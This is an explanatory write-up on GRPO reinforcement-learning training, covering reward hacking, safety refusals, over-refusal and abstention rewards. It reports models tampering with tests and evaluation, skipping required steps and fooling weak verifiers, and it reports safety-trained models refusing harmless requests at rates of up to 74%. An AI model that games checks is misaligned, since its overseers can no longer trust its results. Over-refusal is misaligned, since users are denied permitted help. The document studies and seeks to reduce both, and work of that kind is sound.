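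In a comparison of three example runs, the model also moved much further from the reference model on the hard problem than on the easy and medium ones. Some of this drift is unavoidable. Raising a success rate from p to q requires a KL divergence on that prompt of at least:

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Going from 80% to 99% requires a drift of at least 0.18, while going from 1% to 99% requires at least 4.5, or 25 times as much. Large drift therefore means that whatever the rewarded answer contains, good or bad, has changed the model a lot, but it doesn't prove that the model has learned a shortcut.

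Wrong answer keys cause a related problem. One of the paper's harmful examples asks for the total cost of 14 days of pills, but the key gives the cost of a single day. The model's correct answer is marked wrong, and only a wrong answer can earn the reward. Such problems look hard in a log, so a search for hard problems also picks up problems with wrong keys.

### Exploits by finished models

Two studies tested finished models on tasks of varying difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step work with files and code, where they could take shortcuts such as skipping required steps or tampering with the evaluation. Each step had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard version, compared with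 12 on the standard one.

The exploit rate was higher on the hard version for all 13 models. It rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thaman warns that the increases for models starting near zero are not individually statistically significant. The analysis also counts steps within the same task as separate observations, which probably makes the error ranges too narrow.

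*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles in which a model must find a general rule that separates two groups of trains. A weak verifier checks only whether the proposed rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing individual trains by name. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, since only a general rule would still work.

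There were 40 of these shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of the total. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it found a real rule for 3% and used a shortcut on 74%. The full GPT-5 solved 50% of them and used one shortcut in 250 puzzles.

A lack of honest success can't fully explain why models take shortcuts. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini solved 44% of the hardest puzzles instead of 8%, but the number of shortcuts it took across all levels also rose, from 0 to 84. A model needs the ability to find an exploit as well as an incentive to use it.

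These tests measure only how models behave after training, so they don't show how the models learned to exploit verifiers or whether comparing answers within groups contributed.

### Exploits that emerge during training

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the puzzles, one with the weak verifier and one with the renaming check. With the weak verifier, a gap between the two measures opened around step 250 and reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The weak verifier caused the shortcuts in this setting, but the experiment didn't vary the difficulty of the puzzles.

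Wu and Tang (2026) did vary difficulty in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They used GRPO to train two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems, sampling 16 answers per prompt. They deliberately let the models alter the tests that determined the reward. Both models first tried to alter the tests but failed, then turned to solving the problems. They rarely solved the medium and hard ones, and after about 25 steps they went back to altering the tests and succeeded. This pattern appeared with all five random seeds.

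On a mixture of easy and medium problems, the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly. The smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, solved fewer and went back to exploiting the tests. In a further experiment, Wu and Tang kept the same problems but limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, allowing at most 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 of the 256 answers per step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to the exploit.

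This is the most direct evidence that exploits spread when honest successes are too rare to outweigh them. However, it comes from small models and one unusually easy exploit. Wu and Tang also did not test whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation made the problem worse.

### Dropping hard prompts

The best remedy is to fix the verifier, because that removes no hard problems from training. In Thaman's tests, stricter checks and less access to evaluation files cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without a significant change in task success. When the trainer can't find or close every gap in the verifier, the simplest fallback is to remove prompts with very low success rates.

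In the MATH experiments, dropping every problem with no success in eight attempts did not lower the average score, but stricter filters led to lower scores. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1 when trained on problems solved within eight attempts, 34.9 with a limit of four attempts and 34.3 with a limit of two. The stricter filters also left fewer problems to train on, which may explain part of the difference.

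A trainer could instead keep the prompts and discard any group with exactly one success. This removes groups where the only success is an exploit, but it also removes 83% of the mixed groups on a prompt with a 5% success rate, 67% at a 10% rate, and only 3% at a 50% rate. The model would rarely learn from its first successes on a hard problem.

Rewriting the problems avoids some of this loss. The sample-difficulty study reversed each hard problem by supplying the answer and asking for one of the numbers in the question. Training on these versions gave an average score of 36.9, versus 31.9 for the original hard problems. But this works only for problems with numbers that can be recovered from the answer.

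### Checking rare successes

Another option is to accept a lone success only after a second check. If the answer fails this check, the trainer gives it the same reward as the other failures, so the whole group counts as failed. Suppose half of the lone successes are undeserved, and a second grader catches 90% of those but also rejects 10% of the real ones. Then 90% of the answers that pass are real successes, but the model loses one real success in ten.

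People can't read every lone success in a large run, but they can read a random sample. If they read 60 and find nothing wrong, the share of bad ones in the run is below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

Resampling from the model can help detect lucky guesses. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes cutting off a correct answer after 90% of its reasoning and having the model generate new endings. If these are often wrong, the reasoning didn't really lead to the answer. Short correct answers were less reliable by this measure. The check wouldn't catch an exploit that works every time.

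A trained grader can check every correct answer for flaws. Ding and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters that found 91.4% of the flawed answers in their test set, and 87.5% of the answers it flagged were flawed. Using it added less than 20% to training time. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 51.0 to 54.8.

Adding more graders helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

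### Discounting before normalization

A trainer may suspect an answer without being sure enough to reject it. The natural response is to reduce its reward, but GRPO can undo the reduction. The table shows the advantages when seven honest attempts have a reward of 0 and a suspicious answer has a reward of 1:

| Treatment of the suspicious answer | Its advantage | Advantage of each honest failure |
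|---|---|---|
| None | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Reward cut to 0.1, then GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Reward cut to 0.1, then mean-centering only | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Advantage cut to a tenth after GRPO | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| Reward cut to 0, then GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| Reward cut to −1, then GRPO | −2.65 | +0.38 |

Discounting a suspicious answer after normalization weakens the push toward the exploit, but the honest attempts still get the full penalty for scoring below it. Wu and Tang discount before normalization, so that the group's mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lower reward. But the order alone isn't enough if the suspicious answer still scores slightly above the failures, because dividing by the standard deviation then restores its full advantage. The discount has to bring its reward down to theirs or below, or the trainer has to leave out the division.

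Ding and colleagues' method deliberately keeps the full advantage for a flawed correct answer. They give a sound correct answer 1, a flawed correct answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. A flawed answer among seven wrong ones still gets an advantage of +2.65, which turns negative only when sound answers outnumber wrong ones. They consider flawed answers helpful early in training. When they treated flawed answers as wrong from the start, the final results were better than with ordinary rewards, but early progress was slower.

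Wu and Tang measure suspicion from the model's internal activity, using a direction that separates sentences about taking shortcuts from sentences about doing the job properly. For answers that score above the group's average on this measure, they multiply the reward by:

1 − α × σ(z)

Here z is how many standard deviations the answer's score lies above the average, σ is a function that rises from 0.5 toward 1 as z grows, and α sets the strength. The multiplier is always positive when α = 1, and many exploits therefore still score above honest failures, but it is always negative when α = 2, which puts every flagged exploit below honest failures. Consistent with this, raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's exploit rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

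Without the discount, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests 99.9% of the time and could honestly solve only 1.2% of the test problems. The discount with α = 2 raised the honest solve rate to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% when the model could not alter the tests during training.

A false alarm can turn the only real solution into the most heavily penalized answer in the group. When Wu and Tang applied the same discount in training without access to the tests, accuracy was 15.0% instead of 15.2%, so false alarms lowered accuracy only slightly on average. We can't tell from that average whether accuracy fell more on the hardest problems, where successes are rare.

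## Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Safety training typically gives a reward of 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and 0 for the opposite. A well-trained model earns the 1 almost every time, while a poorly trained one may comply with some harmful requests every time. Either way, all eight answers in a group get the same reward and every advantage is zero:

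| Request | What all eight answers do | Reward | What the model still has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuse | 1 | Nothing, if the refusals last |
| Harmful | Comply | 0 | To refuse |
| Harmless | Help | 1 | Nothing, if the help lasts |
| Harmless | Refuse | 0 | To help |

The second and fourth rows show failures that GRPO can't correct directly. In the other two rows, the model already behaves correctly, but training on other prompts might change that.

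### How much of a batch still teaches safety

Suppose a batch has 512 prompts. One in ten is a safety prompt with a 99% success rate, and the rest are mathematics problems with a 50% success rate. If the model samples eight answers per prompt, 7.7% of the safety groups contain both good and bad answers, compared with 99.2% of the mathematics groups. Dynamic sampling keeps only these mixed groups, which are about 4 of the 51 safety groups and 457 of the 461 mathematics groups. This cuts the safety share of the batch from 10% to about 0.9%.

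Discarding the uniform safety groups matters mainly if the recipe includes a KL penalty, because it removes that penalty from more than 90% of the safety prompts.

The share changes with the success rate on the safety prompts:

| Success rate on safety prompts | Safety share of the mixed groups |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 6.0% |
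| 1% | 0.9% |

A model that refuses harmful requests 99% of the time and one that complies 99% of the time produce the same share of prompts whose sampled answers are all good or all bad, so this share alone doesn't show how safe the model is.

### Leaving out requests the model already refuses

For efficiency, *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes every prompt with a measured success rate of 0 or 1 before safety training, calling such prompts "mathematically redundant". Its proof is the familiar one that equal rewards give zero advantages. The proof covers both extremes, but efficiency justifies removing only the prompts with a success rate of 1. Removing those with a success rate of 0 excludes the requests on which the model most needs to improve.

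Some evidence suggests that training a model on refusals it already gives adds little. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if a safety classifier accepted all five. A prompt that gets a safe answer 99% of the time passes this filter 95% of the time, while one that gets a safe answer half the time passes only 3% of the time. Supervised training on the remaining answers did not make an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model safer. Its average error on four safety tests went from 19.6% to 21.3%.

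Omitted refusals also have some protection, because their prompts return to training when the model starts to fail on them. If the success rate in the example falls from 99% to 95%, safety prompts' share of the mixed groups rises from 0.9% to 3.6%, and most of the new groups contain a single failure, which gets an advantage of −2.65. This works only if the run keeps sampling the prompts, as dynamic sampling does. A filter applied once before training removes them permanently. The training prompts also have to resemble the requests on which refusals weaken, and failures too rare to sample are not corrected.

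A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can get worse at it with further training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested OLMo 3, a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version, the share of unsafe answers on the AILuminate benchmark rose from 4.8% after supervised training to 9.8% after the final reinforcement learning stage. Two runs of the same supervised checkpoint differed by only 0.6 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it came during the intermediate DPO stage, which doesn't use group averages, so uniform groups can't be the whole cause.

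None of the comparisons in this section isolate what happens to refusals when safety prompts stop producing a signal. A direct test would start with a model that refuses reliably and train it on mathematics in three ways: with safety prompts kept in every batch, with safety prompts dropped whenever their groups are uniform, and with no safety prompts. Each version would use the same number of mathematics groups per update. If refusals on new requests weaken equally in the first two versions, dropping uniform groups does no harm. The trainer would have to repeat the test with a KL penalty, because without one the first two versions differ only in how the software averages the update.

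### Harmful requests the model keeps answering

Chen and colleagues document the more serious case in *Rethinking GRPO* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts, with binary safety rewards and eight answers per prompt. In half of the groups, all eight answers were unsafe. The success rate probably varies by prompt, and the model almost never refuses some of them. If every prompt had the same success rate, it would be 8.3%, and larger groups would help a good deal.

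Chen and colleagues measured the growing variety of these unsafe answers with semantic entropy, which is high when answers differ in meaning, not only in wording. They attribute the increase to the flattening effect of an entropy bonus, described earlier.

The experiment's settings probably made this effect unusually strong. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty each had a weight of 1.0, while other recipes often omit the entropy bonus and use a KL weight between 0.001 and 0.05. Unsafe answers persist because there are no safe ones to reinforce, but their variety may grow much less in a run without an entropy bonus.

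Plain GRPO had mixed results on four models. In the table, each cell gives the percentage before training, after GRPO and after Beacon, the method that Chen and colleagues propose. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, and the XSTest prompts are harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. The average also includes two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Lower is better throughout:

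| Model | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Refusals on XSTest | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3 / 32.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.8 / 1.2 | 22.6 / 24.9 / 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 / 2.2 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 2.0 / 1.2 | 19.6 / 15.5 / 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 63.6 / 24.0 / 16.9 | 1.2 / 6.4 / 0.4 | 43.7 / 24.7 / 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 54.0 / 7.7 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 25.6 / 0.4 | 39.1 / 16.1 / 6.3 |

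The two DeepSeek models gave many harmful answers at first, and GRPO greatly reduced them. On the 8-billion-parameter version, GRPO also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 0.4% to 25.6% and lowered average reasoning accuracy from 67.7% to 63.3%.

The result for Qwen3-4B on StrongREJECT is the most worrying, because the model refused most of these requests before training and many fewer afterwards. The entropy bonus is one possible cause, since it also acts on groups in which every answer refuses and makes rare harmful answers more likely there. If we treat refusing and complying as the only two outcomes, the flattening formula with equal weights raises compliance from 8% to 23%. At that rate, however, many groups would contain both refusals and harmful answers, and the rewards would then counteract the increase. Qwen3-8B improved under the same method, so the entropy bonus can't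 be a complete explanation.

### How Beacon works

Beacon changes four parts of the training:

1. It sorts the eight answers by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest and so on, and keeps the three pairs with the widest gaps.
2. On every harmful prompt, it adds supervised training on a stored safe answer.
3. It rewards answers to harmful prompts for safety alone. For harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of two numbers, the safety score and the average of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty.
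4. It adds a KL penalty on harmless prompts that pulls the model toward its behavior before safety training.

The second change gives the model a good answer to learn from when all its own answers are unsafe. The third prevents a polite refusal of a harmless question from earning full reward just because it is safe. The fourth still has an effect when all eight answers to a harmless prompt are equally good.

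Beacon had the lowest average error on all four models. When four automated attack methods rewrote requests for 300 harmful behaviors to get past the model's refusals, they succeeded 1.3% of the time on average after Beacon and 11.8% after GRPO. Human annotators rated a sample of the Qwen3-8B results and found an average error of 1.9% for Beacon and 16.8% for GRPO, close to the automated figures.

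### What Beacon's ablations imply

These results don't establish that uniform groups caused GRPO's problems, because Beacon also changes the reward and adds safe answers written in advance. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method on Qwen3-8B, for which plain GRPO had an average error of 15.5%:

| Version | Average error | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer filtering only | 5.2% | 10.2% |
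| Filtering and safe answers | 2.4% | 14.4% |
| Everything except safe answers | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Everything except answer filtering | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Complete method | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Without the supervised safe answers, the error is still only 4.7%, so those answers account for a small part of the improvement over GRPO. The filter alone brings the error to 5.2%, which is puzzling because it can't help when every answer in a group is unsafe and all the rewards are tied.

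More of the gain may come from the reward than from the filter. Beacon uses a reward model that grades safety on a continuous scale, so unsafe answers usually get different scores. The model can then learn from a prompt even when all eight answers are harmful, but the least harmful one gets a positive advantage. Comparing graded rewards with right-or-wrong rewards, with everything else unchanged, would settle whether the reward matters more.

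The ablation figures are also inconsistent. If the average covers the same four tests as before, the 14.4% refusal rate on XSTest alone would add 3.6 points to it, but the reported average for that version is 2.4%, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact differences.

Chen and colleagues also tried three existing methods they describe as remedies for vanishing advantages. On Qwen3-8B, the average error was 16.1% with GDPO, 16.1% with NGRPO and 16.5% with MDP-GRPO, no better than with plain GRPO. Nonzero advantages are evidently not enough if they don't lead the model toward safe answers.

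### Supervised training on the model's own refusals

A model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to refuse it. Lee and colleagues use this in their method, THINKSAFE:

1. Add an instruction to each harmful prompt stating that it is harmful and that the model should refuse.
2. Sample a response from the model, including its reasoning.
3. Keep the response if a safety classifier accepts it.
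4. Train the model to give that response to the original prompt, without the instruction.
5. Include the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts in the same training.

The instruction works like the hints for mathematics problems described earlier, and supervised training transfers the refusal to the original request.

Lee and colleagues compared this with GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The average error covers the same four safety tests that Chen and colleagues used:

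| Training | Average safety error | Reasoning accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | none |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 hours |
| THINKSAFE | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 hours |
| THINKSAFE with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 hours |

With the KL penalty, THINKSAFE was safer than GRPO, nearly as accurate and about six times faster, even including the time to generate the data. The comparison covers one small model, and Lee and colleagues did not measure the share of uniform groups. On Qwen3-8B, *Rethinking GRPO* reports an average error of 4.5% for THINKSAFE and 15.5% for GRPO, so the advantage is not limited to the smallest model.

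### Two training stages in CHASE

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first with GRPO and then with supervised training, to resist harmful requests that another model had rewritten to avoid a refusal. The GRPO stage used about 800 plain harmful requests, which Llama already refused, and about 800 rewritten ones, which it answered. They left out harmless prompts because Llama already handled them well and the groups of answers sampled for them would have given almost no signal.

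A harmful answer earned a reward of 0, while a refusal earned at least 0.55, plus a bonus for explaining the refusal and offering a constructive alternative. When all six answers in a group comply, the training signal is near zero, as Markasserithodi and colleagues say. They say the same of groups where all six refuse, but the bonus makes the rewards in those groups differ slightly. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, the model then gets full-sized updates about how to phrase a refusal on requests it already refuses.

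After the GRPO stage, the model refused 48% of the rewritten requests, up from none. It must have either refused some by chance during training or learned from updates on other requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled several answers to each rewritten request at a high temperature and kept the best refusal. When no sample refused, another language model wrote the refusal. The supervised stage used equal parts of these refusals, refusals of plain harmful requests, and helpful answers to harmless ones.

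The final model's average score for harmful compliance fell by 43% across five attack methods that it had not trained on. The score reflects whether the model refused and how specific and convincing a harmful answer was. Markasserithodi and colleagues did not test supervised training without the GRPO stage, so the contribution of each stage is unclear.

### GRPO on a small set of safety prompts

Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, learned nothing from 30 safety prompts when trained with GRPO. They wanted to make it safer without making it worse at mathematics. During training, a system prompt instructed the model to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They removed this prompt for the final test because users of an open model may not include it.

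Their explanation is that the system prompt made the model refuse in all eight answers, so the groups became uniform. A run of 300 steps with eight prompts per step uses each of 30 prompts about 80 times, and a prompt stops contributing to training once the model handles it reliably. After they enlarged the set to 1,000 prompts, the training reward rose. But they did not report the share of uniform groups, so their explanation is untested.

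Even with 1,000 prompts, the improvement did not carry over to the final test:

| Training | Training prompts | Unsafe answers | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 15.4% | none |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Evolution strategies | 30 | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) |
| ESPG | 30 | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) |

Evolution strategies compare altered copies of a model rather than answers to the same prompt. At each step, the software makes 30 copies with small random changes to the parameters, scores each copy on ten prompts and moves the model toward the changes that scored best. ESPG, the method Latif and colleagues propose, also pulls the parameters back toward their starting values.

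Plain evolution strategies don't depend on differences within a group, yet their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, which suggests that uniform groups were not the main obstacle. Only the version with the pull toward the starting values clearly helped. GRPO had the highest training reward of the three but no clear gain on the test, which suggests that the model learned to follow the system prompt without becoming safer when the prompt was absent.

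The comparison has other weaknesses. Each method had only one run, and GRPO generated 19,200 answers while ESPG generated 90,000. The prompt sets also differed. The untrained model had safely answered 583 of the 800 harmful requests in the GRPO set in a single attempt, even without the system prompt, so many of the groups of answers sampled for these requests were probably uniform from the start.

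### Over-refusal during safety training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can teach it to refuse harmless ones that resemble them. The effect in *DeShortcut-Align* is very large. Liu and colleagues trained three models with plain GRPO and with their own method, which adds harmless prompts designed to look harmful. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after plain GRPO and after their method:

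| Model | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 46.4 / 99.9 / 97.1 | 1.7 / 74.3 / 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 60.9 / 99.5 / 95.0 | 3.0 / 42.3 / 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 / 99.6 / 98.3 | 12.3 / 34.0 / 18.7 |

The last column gives the average refusal rate on three sets of harmless requests that sound sensitive. Anything short of full compliance counts as a refusal, including an answer with an unnecessary warning, which partly explains why the rates are so high.

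In plain GRPO, the reward rose quickly during the first 40 steps and then stayed near its maximum. Over-refusal kept rising until about step 100, after which the training signal almost disappeared. The few remaining failures on harmful requests plausibly kept strengthening refusals in general. Once every harmful request produced a refusal, the updates stopped, and nothing in the reward corrected the refusals of harmless requests.

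However, group comparisons are not the basic cause. PPO, which doesn't use them, raised over-refusal on the 7-billion-parameter model to 79.3%, slightly more than GRPO did. Supervised training raised it to 48.7%.

The most effective remedy was to include harmless prompts that shared key words with the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues masked one token at a time in each harmful request to find the words that most affected the model's refusal. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless request using those words, such as a question about defending against an attack instead of carrying one out. Training rewarded helpful answers to these requests but not refusals.

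When the contrasting prompts were removed from the method, the over-refusal rate was 70.0%. When they were kept but the other main component, which makes refusals less dependent on the chat template, was removed, the rate was 28.7%, so the contrasting prompts account for nearly all of the improvement. They also kept the average reward between about 0.85 and 0.95 instead of letting it reach 1, so the model kept receiving a training signal.

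Ordinary harmless prompts are less useful for this purpose because the model nearly always answers them, so their groups of sampled answers are uniform. CHASE's final model refused none of 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca, the dataset that also supplied the harmless examples for its supervised training, but it complied with only 44.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. It complied with 96% of the questions about public figures but only 8% of the safe requests set in games or fiction, which resemble the rewritten attacks it had learned to refuse.

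A KL penalty on harmless prompts also reduces refusals. When Chen and colleagues added it to the version of Beacon with only filtering and safe answers, the refusal rate on XSTest fell from 14.4% to 7.8%. Adding the separate reward for harmless prompts instead of the penalty lowered the rate to 6.6%, and adding both lowered it to 1.2%.

### Keeping a fixed share of safety prompts

Replacing dropped prompts with others from the same category effectively sets a quota for safety prompts. In the example with 512 prompts, filling 10% of the batch with mixed safety groups requires about 663 safety prompts per step. This raises the total from 568 prompts to about 1,127 and nearly doubles the number of generated answers. If the success rate on safety prompts is 99.9%, filling the quota requires about 6,400 safety prompts per step.

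The quota also changes the objective by making rare safety failures count roughly 12 times as much, because the batch now contains 51 mixed safety groups instead of about four. The trainer may want this, but it also amplifies the safety classifier's mistakes. If the model fails 1% of the time and the classifier wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, about half of the apparent failures are classifier errors. Training would then penalize many good refusals at nearly full strength.

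Keeping all 51 original safety groups in the batch, whether or not their answers all scored the same, and applying a KL penalty to them takes less compute. The penalty preserves good behavior only if the reference model already has it, so the reference should be a copy saved after the model has learned to refuse. Beacon's extra penalty avoids this problem by applying only to harmless prompts. Another option is to train occasionally on stored refusals with supervised learning, which also works on requests that the model still answers every time.

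### What to monitor

Trainers who log all-passed and all-failed groups by category, as suggested earlier, should separate harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. They should count the groups before any filtering. If the success rate on harmful requests falls from 99% to 95%, the share of all-passed groups falls from 92% to 66%, which is easy to notice within a few steps. If all-failed groups become more common among the harmless requests that sound alarming, over-refusal is becoming entrenched and GRPO will soon have no signal to correct it.

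Training logs only cover requests in the training set, so the trainer also needs held-out tests for both kinds of error. These should include rewritten harmful requests and harmless ones that involve fiction or sensitive vocabulary. The trainer should report each result separately, because an average can hide large changes like those of Qwen3-4B on StrongREJECT and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on XSTest.

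The tests should use the conditions users will encounter, without any system prompt added for training, and preferably a different judge from the one that supplied the reward. They should also count missing answers separately from refusals. In one test by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts, and counting the rest as refusals would have made it look safer than it was.

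A trainer needs about 2,300 prompts at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. The 250 harmless prompts in XSTest are enough to reveal a jump from 0.4% to 25.6%, but too few to reliably detect the smaller rise.

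## Honesty and saying "I don't know"

A right-or-wrong reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose a model can't answer a question, and its eight samples are seven wrong guesses and one "I don't know". All eight get a reward of 0, so training neither discourages the guesses nor encourages the abstention. If one guess happens to be right, the abstention's reward is below the group's average, so training makes abstaining less likely. Apart from spillover, this reward never makes abstaining more likely.

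Bottman and Oblomkov report that *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to training, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored that willingness. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) cites a test on 20 datasets in which training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

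The usual remedy is a three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. If one of eight samples says "I don't know" and the other seven are wrong guesses, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65 and each guess −0.38. But this requires the model to say "I don't know" at least occasionally. If all eight samples are wrong guesses, they all get −L and every advantage is zero again, however large L is.

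### When a group favors abstaining

Suppose a group of G samples contains c right answers and w wrong ones, and the rest are abstentions. The mean reward is (c − L × w)/G, so the mean-centered advantage of each abstention is:

(L × w − c)/G

A single group favors abstaining if L × w is greater than c. Over many groups, right and wrong answers occur in the ratio p to 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate when it answers. Abstaining therefore gains on average if L × (1 − p) is greater than p, which puts the threshold at:

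L = p/(1 − p)

If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, the threshold penalty is 2.33. Solving for p gives Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input. Under this rule, the model should answer if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when p is above 50%. With a penalty of 3, p must be above 75%, and with a penalty of 9, above 90%.

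### Abstention rewards on medical questions

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward a for "I don't know". With these rewards, answering pays if p is greater than (1 + a)/2. They used GRPO with eight samples per prompt to train Granite, a 2-billion-parameter model, and Qwen3, with 4 billion. The questions came from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

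| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite switched from never abstaining to always abstaining between the rows that require 37.5% and 50% accuracy. This matches the threshold prediction, because 48% of the answers Granite gave before training were right. Qwen was right 71% of the time when it answered, above every threshold in the table, and it kept answering most questions.

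Jha and colleagues emphasize that Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The first figure comes from a test without the "I don't know" option, and offering the option lowered it to 27.3% before any training. Training then removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. The reward encourages this because it favors "I don't know" when the model's chance of being right is below 65%, which includes questions it gets right half the time. A user might prefer a different trade-off. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

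### When the model never samples "I don't know"

The same approach failed on the open-ended problems in MATH. Before training, Granite responded "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, even when instructed to abstain unless certain. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight answers contains an abstention. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite abstained on 0.0% of the problems, although its right answers rose from 46% to 66%.

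Jha and colleagues attribute the failure to insufficient exploration. The reward also contributed, because a reward of −0.25 for abstaining favors answering any problem that the model solves more than 37.5% of the time. On harder problems, though, abstaining would have earned a higher average reward if the model had tried it.

They then taught the model to abstain with supervised training before reinforcement learning, replacing a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model abstained on 39% of the MATH problems, got 35% right and 26% wrong. The model kept abstaining even though this reward was lower than −0.25, which supports the exploration explanation. But the random labels also taught it to decline problems it could solve.

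Labeling only the problems the model got wrong worked no better. After the supervised stage, about 60% of responses were abstentions, and reinforcement learning didn't undo the damage. From that starting point, increasing the abstention reward from −0.95 to 0 raised abstention on MATH from 5.4% to 96.1%.

### TruthRL

A three-way reward works better when the model already abstains sometimes. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

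| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way, −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-way, 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way, 0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model gave the most right answers but stopped abstaining. The three-way reward with 0 for abstaining more than halved the wrong answers, and right answers still rose by almost eight points. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, so it had learned something about which questions it couldn't answer.

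Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, based on the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. If users value an abstention half as much as a right answer, the reward of 0.5 scores slightly higher.

They also tried giving a full reward for "I don't know" on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the model's score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the list of unanswerable questions going out of date as the model learned.

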